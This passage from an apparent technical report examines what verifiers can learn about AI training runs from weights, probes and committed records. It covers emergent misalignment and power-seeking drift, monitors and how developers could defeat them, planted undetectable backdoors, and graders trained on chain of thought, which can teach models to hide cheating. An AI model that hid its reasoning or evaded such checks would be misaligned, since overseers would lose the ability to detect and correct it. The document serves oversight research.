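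*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the clearest case. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. In each run, some share of the training answers were subtly harmful and the rest were correct. Only that share differed between runs, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same.

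Kaplan then tested the models outside medicine with 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would pass up chances to gain resources, access or influence that it didn't need. An answer counted as aligned only if the model clearly declined. He asked the questions with the model's reasoning on and again with it off, and took internal readings with code that Nghiem and colleagues had published.

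The table's two middle columns give the change in the share of aligned answers relative to a model trained only on correct advice. The last column gives the power-seeking reading as a percentage of its full shift between the models trained on 0% and 100% harmful data.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on (percentage points) | Reasoning off (percentage points) | Internal power-seeking reading |
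|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the answers barely changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful. The test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points when 75% of them were harmful, so it is unlikely to have missed a large effect. By then, the internal reading had made 71% of its full shift. A verifier that tested the model only in its normal setting would have passed it and missed the change visible in its activations.

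When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave very different answers. The model trained on 75% harmful advice then gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than the model trained on correct advice. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when reasoning was on.

The answers without reasoning followed the internal reading fairly well. At 75% harmful, they had also made 71% of their full shift, though at 50% harmful they had made only 35%, compared with 49% for the reading. This agreement makes sense because Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, from activations at a point before any reasoning could begin. The readings show the model's tendency before it reasons, which some reasoning may then override.

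Very little reasoning was enough to hide part of the drift. In a separate experiment with the 75% model, aligned answers fell by 20.9 points with no reasoning and by 4.7 points when Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide part of the drift, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training more influence over the answer. And reasoning brings all the models closer to 100% aligned, which leaves less room for differences between them. That last explanation can't account for much of a 30-point gap.

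Kaplan found little sign that the model used its reasoning to conceal bad intentions. At 75% harmful, the model followed misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer in 6 of 349 replies. This check was coarse because he had validated the classifier it used on answers, not on reasoning.

The experiment is good evidence that probes can find drift that one set of outputs doesn't show. It is weaker evidence that they find drift that no outputs show, because asking the same questions with reasoning off revealed the change without a probe. A verifier with the weights can turn reasoning off itself. If a verifier can only query the developer's service, it may not have that option, and access to activations would then help it find drift it might otherwise miss.

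The result also rests on two models with 8 and 9 billion weights and, for most levels of harmful data, a single training run. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase. Its answers and internal readings had both moved by the time 75% of the data was harmful, though the power-seeking reading had made 94% of its full shift and the answers 61%.

### Small amounts of harmful data

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) makes the stronger claim that harmful fine-tuning data leaves no trace in a model's output until it makes up more than 7.5% of the examples, but that a measurement of activations can detect it at 1%. If so, a developer could hide harmful data from a verifier who sees only the outputs by keeping it at or below 7.5%.

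CANARY compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on 10 to 30 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, it takes the difference between their activations and passes this through a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It discards features that seem to reflect writing style, rebuilds the difference from the rest, and squares its length:

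S(x) = ‖Δĥ(x)‖²

where Δĥ(x) is the filtered difference for prompt x. The verifier averages S over the prompts and compares the result with the average for a fine-tuned model that it knows to be clean.

In the main experiment, Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into the fine-tuning data of a Qwen model with half a billion weights. CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 at every share of harmful data from 1% to 20%. It did no better than guessing on models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens, so the score does not seem to respond to every kind of fine-tuning.

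There is much less evidence for the claim about outputs. Parekh looked for harmful output using a method that exaggerates the differences between the base model and the fine-tuned model as they write. If the base model gives a possible next word a score of 2 and the fine-tuned model gives it 3, the method adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's score, so a multiple of 2 raises it to 5. He applied this to 30 prompts and counted the model as detectable if more than 5% of its answers, or at least two, were harmful.

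At a harmful share of 7.5%, four of the 30 answers were harmful. At lower shares the method didn't reach the threshold, but a test with only 30 answers can easily miss harmful behavior. If 5% of a model's answers were harmful, a sample of 30 would contain at most one harmful answer about 55% of the time. The experiment shows only that one method with 30 prompts didn't detect harm below 7.5% in a very small model, which can't support the claim that the contamination is invisible to "every output-level defense".

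Another of Parekh's results casts doubt on the general claim that probes find drift the outputs do not show. On the related task of telling harmful prompts from others, simply comparing the two models' output probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.96, the same as CANARY's. Those probabilities are outputs, although many commercial services don't reveal them in full. A fairer test of the 7.5% figure would make the same comparison on models trained on data that is 1% to 5% harmful.

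The detection results are also a little strange, because the gap between contaminated and clean models hardly changed with the share of harmful data. It was 3.28 standard deviations at 1%, 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%. One would expect 20 times as much harmful data to move the activations further, and Parekh assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share when estimating CANARY's detection limit. Perhaps the score responds to something that all the contaminated runs had in common and that the amount of harmful data hardly affected.

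When 7.5% of the data was harmful, Kaplan's readings for power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility had moved by no more than 1% of their full shift. The harmlessness reading had moved by 23%, but Kaplan regards it as the noisiest. Activations therefore don't always reveal small amounts of harmful data. These results don't refute CANARY, which measures something different and was tried on other models.

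CANARY did less well in some conditions. With 5% harmful data, its AUROC fell to about 0.82 on SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-weight model, because the scores of clean models varied much more. When Parekh fine-tuned the small Qwen model with a rank-4 LoRA, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86. Like the methods that subtract weights, CANARY needs a trusted base model. The verifier also has to know what score a clean fine-tuned model would get, so it has to find or train one that resembles the developer's model in everything except the harmful data.

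### When calibration fails

Calibration is also a weakness of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor. The table shows how it performed under conditions different from those they calibrated it in.

| What changed | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fine-tuning datasets | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Wording of the instructions that define the directions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning in place of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% |
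| A different model, Phi-4 with 14 billion weights | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| A different model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights | 100% | 0.0% |
| A starting model that was already misaligned | 100% | 0.0% |

With full fine-tuning, the readings still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the alarm threshold was wrong. Drift built up over about 60 steps under LoRA but levelled off within 10 under full fine-tuning. Lowering the threshold reduced misses to 8.9%. But Nghiem and colleagues had to use behavioural results from the same runs to choose the new threshold, so a verifier without such results couldn't have done the same.

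The absence of an alarm can be misleading. A monitor calibrated on smaller models and transferred to the larger Qwen model missed all 55 of its dangerous checkpoints. After recalibration on the larger model's own training runs, it missed 16.4%. Yet the transferred monitor missed none of the dangerous checkpoints from Phi-4, which is the same size but comes from a different family. A verifier would therefore have trouble predicting how well a transferred monitor would work on a new model.

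The monitor probably fails when the starting model is already misaligned, because each reading measures change since the start. If the model begins in a bad state and stays there, h̄ₖ − h̄₀ is small. Recalibration didn't solve this. The recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint at thresholds of up to 15% misaligned answers. At a threshold of 22%, it missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others. A developer could therefore defeat the monitor, as it could defeat subtraction, by supplying a starting model that has already had the harmful training.

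The regressor also needs enough dangerous checkpoints in its calibration data. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues removed all three datasets of harmful advice from the calibration data and used them for testing. The monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint from three of the four models. The remaining calibration data for those three models contained only three dangerous checkpoints in total.

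Long runs cause false alarms because activations keep moving even during harmless training. An alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints in a longer run on ordinary instructions. A version that also used the number of training steps flagged none for three models and 2.8% for the fourth. But a verifier can't establish the number of steps from the weights, so it might have to rely on the developer for that number.

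Fixed probes can also stop working because the model changes how it represents the property. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that training a model against a fixed probe can lower the probe's score without stopping the unwanted behaviour, though a newly fitted probe may still detect the property. The seven trait directions are fixed before fine-tuning starts, so a developer that knows them could try to train the model so that they don't detect its drift. A verifier could guard against this by keeping its directions secret and fitting new probes to the finished model.

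### What caused the change?

Even a perfect probe describes only the model's present state, which many kinds of training can produce. Nghiem and colleagues say that their monitor detects the onset of misalignment but does not identify its cause. In their runs on Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the model in almost the same direction in the space of the seven traits, and differed mainly in how far they moved it.

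Two of the datasets also had effects that their contents wouldn't suggest. Earlier work used the number sequences with sinister associations to cause misalignment, but they didn't cause it in these models. All 12 runs stayed below the 6% threshold, and the monitor never fired. Mistral, however, crossed the threshold at nine checkpoints while training on school mathematics, which was supposed to be the harmless control. Someone guessing the training data from the amount of misalignment would have got both wrong.

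Kaplan found that fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its reading on a power-seeking probe, although the model did not behave in a more self-interested way. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift that harmful answers added. To isolate the effect of harmful content, he had to compare each model with one trained on correct answers to the same questions. Even then, two runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift.

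A developer can make that comparison because it has the data and can train again without the questionable part. A verifier that holds only checkpoints doesn't know what the rest of the data was, so it can't build the matching model. If the power-seeking reading jumps between the eleventh and twelfth of 20 checkpoints, the verifier has good reason to test the twelfth checkpoint more thoroughly and to ask what happened in that interval. The jump could have come from software exploits, bad medical advice, or a large amount of harmless text.

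## Which facts about a run cannot be recovered from its weights?

A better probe might narrow down what caused a jump between the eleventh and twelfth checkpoints. But two different runs can produce exactly the same checkpoints, and then no method that uses only the weights can tell them apart. This can happen even in a model with a single weight.

### Two datasets, one trajectory

Suppose a developer fits the line y = wx to two data points by gradient descent, using both points at every step. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

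L(w) = ½ Σ(wx − y)²

and its gradient is

dL/dw = w Σx² − Σxy

The data affect the gradient only through the sums Σx² and Σxy. Dataset A consists of (3, 5) and (4, 10), so the sums are 9 + 16 = 25 and 15 + 40 = 55. Dataset B consists of (5, 11) and (0, 7), so the sums are 25 + 0 = 25 and 55 + 0 = 55. With a learning rate of 0.02, a step on either dataset gives

new w = w − 0.02(25w − 55) = 0.5w + 1.1

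| Step | w, dataset A | w, dataset B | Loss, dataset A | Loss, dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 17.1 | 39.6 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 5.8 | 28.3 |
| 3 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 2.9 | 25.4 |
| Limit | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 24.5 |

A verifier could have every checkpoint at full precision and still not know whether the developer used dataset A or B. The optimizer state wouldn't help, because the optimizer computes it from the gradients, which are the same for both. The losses differ by 22.5 at every step, because they also depend on Σy², which is 125 for A and 170 for B. A log of the losses would therefore distinguish the two datasets if it was genuine, but a developer that trained on B could easily write down the losses for A.

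The verifier can still use the weights to rule out most datasets. It can infer the ratio of the two sums from the limit of 2.2, and it can calculate the sums themselves, 25 and 55, from three successive checkpoints and the learning rate. Additional checkpoints give it no more information about the dataset.

Dataset B also contains a point, (0, 7), that never affects training because its gradient is zero whatever w is. The developer could change the 7 to a million, or leave the point out, and every checkpoint would stay the same. If the developer claimed that (0, 7) was never in the data, a third party could not use the weights to check.

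### Small batches and large networks

Identical trajectories are harder to get when the developer trains on small batches. With one point per step, dataset A moves the weight from 0 to 0.3 and then to 1.004, while dataset B moves it to 1.1 and leaves it there.

Larger networks also reveal more at each step, because every weight gives the verifier another number. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) proves that two different labelled examples never have the same gradient in a fully connected classifier, where every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the layer before. If the verifier knows the learning rate and has the weights before and after a plain gradient step on one example, only one labelled example could have produced the change.

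With larger batches, the step depends only on an average over the batch. Suliman and colleagues also proved that infinitely many other batches have the same gradient whenever

d·b > d₁(d + b)

where d is the number of inputs per example, b is the batch size and d₁ is the number of neurons in the first layer. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and a first layer of 100 neurons, this is true of any batch of 115 or more. It is never true if the first layer has at least as many neurons as the example has inputs, so the proof doesn't cover those networks.

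These alternative batches may not contain valid data. For example, an alternative image might need pixels with negative brightness. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid alternatives may be computationally infeasible. Finding them is probably even harder for text, because a token can't change by a tiny amount.

A verifier rarely has every step, though, and a finished model contains far too few bits to identify all of its training data. The OLMo 2 checkpoint described earlier has 7 billion weights and had trained on 3,896 billion tokens. With 100,000 possible tokens, recording each one takes 16.6 bits, or about 65 trillion bits in total. At 16 bits per weight, the model has 112 billion bits. There are vastly more possible sequences of tokens than possible models, so many different sequences must lead to the same model. This argument applies to the data as a whole, and doesn't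 show that a developer could add or remove any particular exploit without changing the weights.

Rounding can also make different weights identical. Developers often save models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The weights 0.5000, 0.5003 and 0.4998 from an earlier example would all be saved as 0.5.

Different training methods can produce identical updates too. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and the program multiplies the gradient that would make each answer more likely by that answer's reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the update is the same as for supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers alone, apart from a scaling factor that adjusting the learning rate can cancel. A verifier can't tell from the weights which of the two methods the developer used. More elaborate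 algorithms also make bad answers less likely, and may leave a more distinctive trace.

### Proving that a model has forgotten something

Unlearning means removing the effect of certain data from a finished model. Developers sometimes claim to have done this, for example after someone asks them to delete personal data. In exact unlearning, the developer trains the model again without the data. In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the weights until they are close to those that retraining would have produced.

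*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither the final weights nor the checkpoints can prove that unlearning took place. If training without the deleted data could have led to the same weights, the original model already meets the definition of approximate unlearning, and the developer can claim to have unlearned the data without changing the model.

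To show that this can happen, they use the fact that averages over large batches vary little. If the updates from single examples have a total variance of σ², the average over b examples has a variance of σ²/b. The chance that this average is at least ε away from its expected value is at most

σ² / (bε²)

Suppose σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1. With 10,000 examples in a batch, the chance that the batch's update is 0.1 or more away from the expected update is at most 1%, so two independent batches give updates within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time. With large enough batches, the developer can match a step as closely as they like using different data.

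However, the proof assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples from the same source as the originals. Exploits and ordinary programs come from different sources, and their average updates may differ however large the batches are. The theorem therefore shows that some datasets have substitutes, but not that a particular collection of exploits does.

Thudi and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They replaced batches containing a particular image with batches without it, and measured the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones. The distance could be less than 10⁻⁴, and with large batches it was about 10⁻⁶.

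Whether 10⁻⁶ is small enough to go undetected depends on how precisely an honest developer's training can be repeated. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so repeating a training step on the same data can give slightly different weights.

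Suliman and colleagues measured these honest errors on four networks, ranging from 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, and compared them with the errors from published methods of substituting data.

| What the verifier re-runs | Distance from the recorded weights |
|---|---|
| The true batch, in 32-bit numbers | About 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ |
| The true batch, in bfloat16 | Up to about 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A batch with every example replaced, in 32-bit numbers | At least 10,000 times the largest honest error |
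| A batch with every example replaced, in bfloat16 | About 100 times the largest honest error |
| A batch of 100 with one example replaced, in bfloat16 | At best, 1 to 10 times the largest honest error |

On a similar digit network, with batches of 1,000, the honest error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of processor and 10⁻⁷ between two types. A verifier that had first measured honest errors would therefore have noticed the 10⁻⁶ error that Thudi and colleagues achieved.

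Choosing a cut-off is difficult, though. When Suliman and colleagues made the software add numbers in a fixed order, the error fell to zero on the same type of processor but was about 10⁻⁶ between types. A verifier would have to allow some error to avoid rejecting an honest developer who used different hardware, but it would then also accept close substitutes. Substitution is easier with large batches, low precision and few forbidden examples. Frontier developers generally use large batches and low precision, and nobody has shown that the reassuring results for small networks hold at that scale.

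*The Measure of Deception* (2025) provides some theoretical support for the view that substitutes are rare. It considers all the data points whose gradient matches the original to within a tolerance of ε, and limits the size of this set to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model's gradients. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the limit 10 billion times smaller. A data point picked at random is thus very unlikely to match. That doesn't rule out one that somebody has engineered to match, which is what a dishonest developer would look for.

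Suliman's reply makes it riskier for a developer to give a false account of its data, but it doesn't help a verifier that has no account to check. If the developer supplies 20 checkpoints and no data, the verifier has no batch to re-run.

### A trait from data that do not show it

A verifier cannot always infer what a model was trained on from what it learned. For example, a model can develop a strong preference for cats without being trained on text about cats. Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

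*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model, the teacher, was told to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and to continue sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, was then fine-tuned on those numbers. The student sometimes picked up the trait, although the numbers never mentioned it. When asked about its favourite animal, it might reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

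Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and showed it in an open Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, the effect may not occur in models trained without LoRA, but many developers use it.

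A verifier that finds a trait in a model's weights can't conclude that the training data displayed it. Even a verifier that read every line of the data might find only numbers. To explain the trait, it would then need to know which model wrote the numbers and what instructions that model had.

This also complicates a developer's claim that it excluded certain data from training. A developer could truthfully say that it used no text about cats and still have passed on the teacher's trait. If that trait were a willingness to write exploits, the developer might likewise be able to pass it on without using any exploits.

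### Claims of absence

To establish from the weights that the exploits were left out of training, a verifier would have to know that no admissible run with the exploits could have produced the same weights. If even one could have, the weights can't establish this, whether or not that run took place. Evidence that data was included can be much stronger, as the tiny p-values from the test of training order showed.

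A verifier can put an upper bound on how much forbidden data a developer used. Suppose a test flags 95% of models trained on 1,000 exploits, 6% of models trained on ten, and 5% of models trained on none. If the test doesn't flag a model, the odds that the developer used 1,000 exploits rather than none fall by a factor of 19, but the odds that it used ten rather than none hardly change.

Developers do claim that certain things were absent from a training run. Anthropic made several such claims in its April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. It said that it had excluded public alignment tests from the training data by using canary strings, which are unique strings that test creators put in their files so that developers can filter those files out. It also said that it had built no close copies of its alignment tests for training and hadn't trained the model directly against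 its monitors.

A verifier could check whether Mythos assigns a canary string a surprisingly high probability, which would mean the filter had probably failed. Even if it doesn't, Mythos might still have trained on a copy of the test with the string removed. The claims about close copies and monitors are harder to test because the verifier has no specific text to look for.

### What never enters the update

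A fact about a run can affect a checkpoint only if it affects the starting weights, the optimizer state, the data in a batch or the update rule.

The time a run took, for example, cannot be recovered from its weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. If nothing else had changed, a model would have had the same weights with or without the pause. OpenAI also said that its largest planned run was on hold, and a run that hasn't started has no weights to examine.

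A model's weights also don't reveal whether the developer trained other models that it abandoned or held back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) disclosed that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which no one could have discovered by examining only its released models. A withheld model might influence later ones if the developer trains them on its answers, but a verifier would have trouble distinguishing those answers from those of any similar model.

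Selection among runs can mislead a verifier more directly. Suppose a developer trains 20 models with different seeds, and each gives a misaligned answer 5% of the time. Each model has about an 8% chance of giving no misaligned answers on a 50-question test, so there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score. The developer can release that model and report its score. Its weights are exactly what they would have been if the developer had trained no others, so the verifier can't detect the selection from them. The verifier can correct for it here by asking 50 new questions, on which the released model has only an 8% chance of a perfect score.

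The weights also reveal little about the total computing used. Besides abandoned runs, that total can include work that has no effect on the released model. In the example with one weight, half of the arithmetic on dataset B goes into a point that never moves the weight. In reinforcement learning that compares several answers to a question, the model learns nothing if all the answers get the same score, although it had to write them all. Monitoring also uses computing, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.

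A third party can't tell from the weights whether a developer used some data only for filtering, because such data affect the model through what the developer leaves out. Suppose one developer trains a filter on known exploits and uses it to remove 1,000 files from a collection of a million. Another developer starts with only the other 999,000 files. If they train in the same way, they get the same model, although only one of them used exploits. Anthropic filters its fine-tuning data with the same tools that it uses to monitor reinforcement learning. Whether data used only for filtering count as training data depends on the definition.

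### What could the grader see?

In reinforcement learning, a developer often has another model, the grader, score the answers. If the grader can see the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and gives lower scores when that reasoning shows that the model cheated, the model may learn to leave this out. Anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning would then lose an important way to detect cheating.

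OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation could include a claim about what graders see, but a verifier couldn't check the claim from the weights, because the update depends on the score, not on what the grader saw. If a grader saw the reasoning but gave every answer the same score it would have given without seeing it, the weights would be identical.

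Both companies have found that their graders had access to more information than intended. Anthropic disclosed that in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the code that computes rewards. The affected episodes involved computer use, office tasks, and some science and engineering. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with the weights, the training data and unlimited access to the model, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning.

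OpenAI made a similar discovery when it scanned its past training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of exposure. Before publishing its findings, it consulted Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that the exposure did no harm. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Its measure of how well the models' reasoning reveals misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and got much the same result.

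Redwood Research found this evidence moderately strong but pointed out that it could miss a narrow change in the model's reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (attempts at a task). Suppose the model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of those and got a lower score each time. That would be only 15 in every million trajectories (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake), but the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same.

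Even a clear change in the reasoning would not prove that a grader had seen that reasoning. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on bad habits of reasoning. Training on answers alone can also affect the reasoning.

The grader's inputs are much better evidence than the weights. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that checking 100 random inputs would probably have revealed the error that affected 8% of episodes. If the samples were independent, the chance of including at least one affected episode would be over 99.9%. An earlier error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random inputs would have had at most a 1% chance of including one.

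### Intent and hidden behaviour

Weights also can't reveal intent, as the two kinds of mistake that Redwood Research describes show. Redwood attributes the exposures in Opus 4.6 and later models to technical errors, but an exposure in the older Claude Opus 4 to unclear priorities about whether to avoid this kind of training at all. A developer that exposed the reasoning deliberately, with the same code and data, would have got the same weights as one that did so by accident.

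A verifier also cannot tell from the weights whether a developer left a problem alone deliberately or failed to notice it. Anthropic says that it deliberately did not correct some known issues, such as whistleblowing by the model, because it hadn't analysed their causes well enough. The weights would have been the same if it had not noticed them. To distinguish the two cases, a verifier would need internal messages, records of decisions or testimony from employees.

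The weights sometimes contain information that the verifier is looking for but has no practical way to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for some learning methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain planted behaviours, even with full access to the weights and training data.

### Which claims can the weights support?

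The table assumes that the verifier has the developer's checkpoints, can get public models and candidate texts, and can train comparison models. "Supported" means that the verifier can find good evidence for the claim, but not necessarily prove it.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a certain score on a test | Supported | The verifier can run the test |
| The model descends from a named public model | Supported | Related models have similar weights, and the verifier can download the original |
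| The developer fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 8 | Supported, with a trusted reference | Few other procedures change every matrix along just eight directions |
| Fine-tuning taught the model to comply with harmful requests | Supported, with a trusted reference | The change resembles those in comparison models, if the verifier has chosen them well |
| The model trained on a given collection of texts | Supported | It predicts them better than new texts of the same kind |
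| The model first saw those texts late in the run | Only bounded | A jump in memorisation dates them to the gap between two checkpoints |
| Harmful examples made up a certain share of the fine-tuning data | Only bounded | Scores rank similar models but also depend on the training settings |
| The run took a certain number of steps or amount of computing | Only bounded | The distance travelled gives a minimum if the verifier knows the largest possible step |
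| The developer used reinforcement learning | Not identifiable in general | Some supervised fine-tuning produces the same updates |
| Certain data stayed out of training | Not identifiable | Tests can make large amounts unlikely but can't exclude small ones |
| The model has unlearned certain data | Not identifiable | Other data might have led to the same weights |
| The developer abandoned no runs and did not pick the best of several | Not identifiable | Other runs don't change this model's weights |
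| The developer used certain data only for filtering | Not identifiable | The same data may remain without a filter |
| Graders could not see the chain of thought | Not identifiable | The update depends on the score, not on what the grader could see |
| A departure from the declared procedure was accidental | Not identifiable | The same procedure gives the same weights whatever the motive |
| The model contains no planted behaviour | Not identifiable in general | Some planted behaviours escape every efficient inspection |

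## What does evidence fixed during the run add?

A verifier may learn almost nothing from weights alone, but the same weights can become strong evidence once the developer has to supply a training run that reproduces them. Shavit made this argument about the weights on a single chip. Developers split a large model across many chips, and each chip holds one piece, called a shard. Under Shavit's proposal, the chip's built-in software copies the shard at random moments during training and logs a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint of the file. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same hash.

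Shavit calls the shard useless on its own, because the verifier doesn't know the rest of the weights or even how many other shards there are. It becomes useful when the developer has to produce a training record that leads to it, because a false record will probably lead to a different shard. A shard with a million weights has 2 to the power of a million possible values, even with every weight rounded to a single bit, and the data, settings and random seed determine almost exactly which one appears.

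The one-weight model fitted to two datasets shows that a false record can sometimes lead to the right weights. Shavit's argument requires only that such records are too hard to find for a large network, which he presents as plausible but not proven.

### Commit, choose, replay

A developer can make its record hard to change by publishing commitments, which are usually hashes of the data, code and checkpoints that it will reveal later. A check based on commitments has four steps:

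1. Before training, the developer commits to the data in order, the code, the settings and the seed. As training goes on, it commits to each checkpoint and optimizer state.
2. The verifier then chooses some stretches of the run at random.
3. The developer reveals the data and checkpoints for those stretches, and the verifier confirms that they match the commitments. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each stretch and repeats the training.
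4. The verifier compares its result with the checkpoint that the developer committed to at the end of the stretch, and accepts small differences.

Fixing evidence during the run takes away several freedoms that a developer has when it hands over 20 checkpoints afterward. A developer that can choose its data last can construct a batch whose gradient pushes the weights in whatever direction a false record requires. If it has to fix the data and their order first, it doesn't know what the weights will be when it reaches each batch.

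The developer has to make its commitments before the verifier chooses which stretches of the run to repeat. Otherwise the developer could do honest work on only those stretches.

Replay also tests cause and effect, which a jump in memorisation can't do. The verifier trains one checkpoint on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If the developer secretly added a batch of exploits, a replay without them should produce different weights.

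However, a published hash proves only that a file existed by a given date. A developer could train a model in secret, prepare a false record at leisure, and then publish the hashes one by one as though training were under way. Shavit's chip logs make this harder, because the shards come from the chip's memory while the chip is working, and the developer has to account for each shard the verifier finds.

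Shavit says it's not obvious how to extend early commitment to reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way. The developer could commit to each batch as it appears, but would already know the current weights by then.

### How much to replay

Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, and k of the steps in the run are invalid. If a replay always exposes an invalid step, the chance of catching at least one is

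1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of steps replayed | 1 invalid step | 30 invalid steps | 300 invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

A replay rate of 1% is therefore enough to catch a long programme of undeclared training, but very unlikely to catch a short one. The 1,000 exploits would fill slightly more than one step of the GPT-2 run. A developer that trained on them in two undeclared steps would have a 98% chance of avoiding detection. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad step, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run.

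The same arithmetic explains most of the made-up training that SciCheck missed. If a tenth of a run is made up, the chance that ten random stretches all miss that part is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

### From proving ownership to proving data

Jia and colleagues introduced a scheme of this kind, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, reasoning that only the party that trained it has the full record. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, re-runs training between some neighbouring checkpoints, and accepts the record if the results are close enough. Other researchers later forged records that passed these checks, apparently with less computation than honest training.

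Verifying a developer's claims about its own training run is harder than exposing a thief who claims to own a stolen model. The developer has the true record and can alter it, while the thief doesn't have it and wants to spend less than the original training cost. Shavit also points out that a developer might be willing to pay double that cost to hide a violation.

Choi and colleagues designed Proof-of-Training-Data with this kind of developer in mind. In their scheme, the data determine the random seed:

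s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins its inputs end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random number generator then turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data.

Changing one character in one example produces a different seed and a completely different data order. So if a developer trains on one dataset and later declares another, the declared order won't fit its checkpoints. The verifier can test the fit with the memorisation measure, using about 1% of the data. For a given stretch of data, the measure peaks on average at the checkpoint right after the model trains on it. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, not counting any replays.

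The memorisation test also exposes two ways of faking a sequence of checkpoints. If a developer joins two runs, the checkpoints after the join show no memorisation of the data declared before it. If the developer fills the gap with averages of two checkpoints, those averages lack the usual peak in memorisation.

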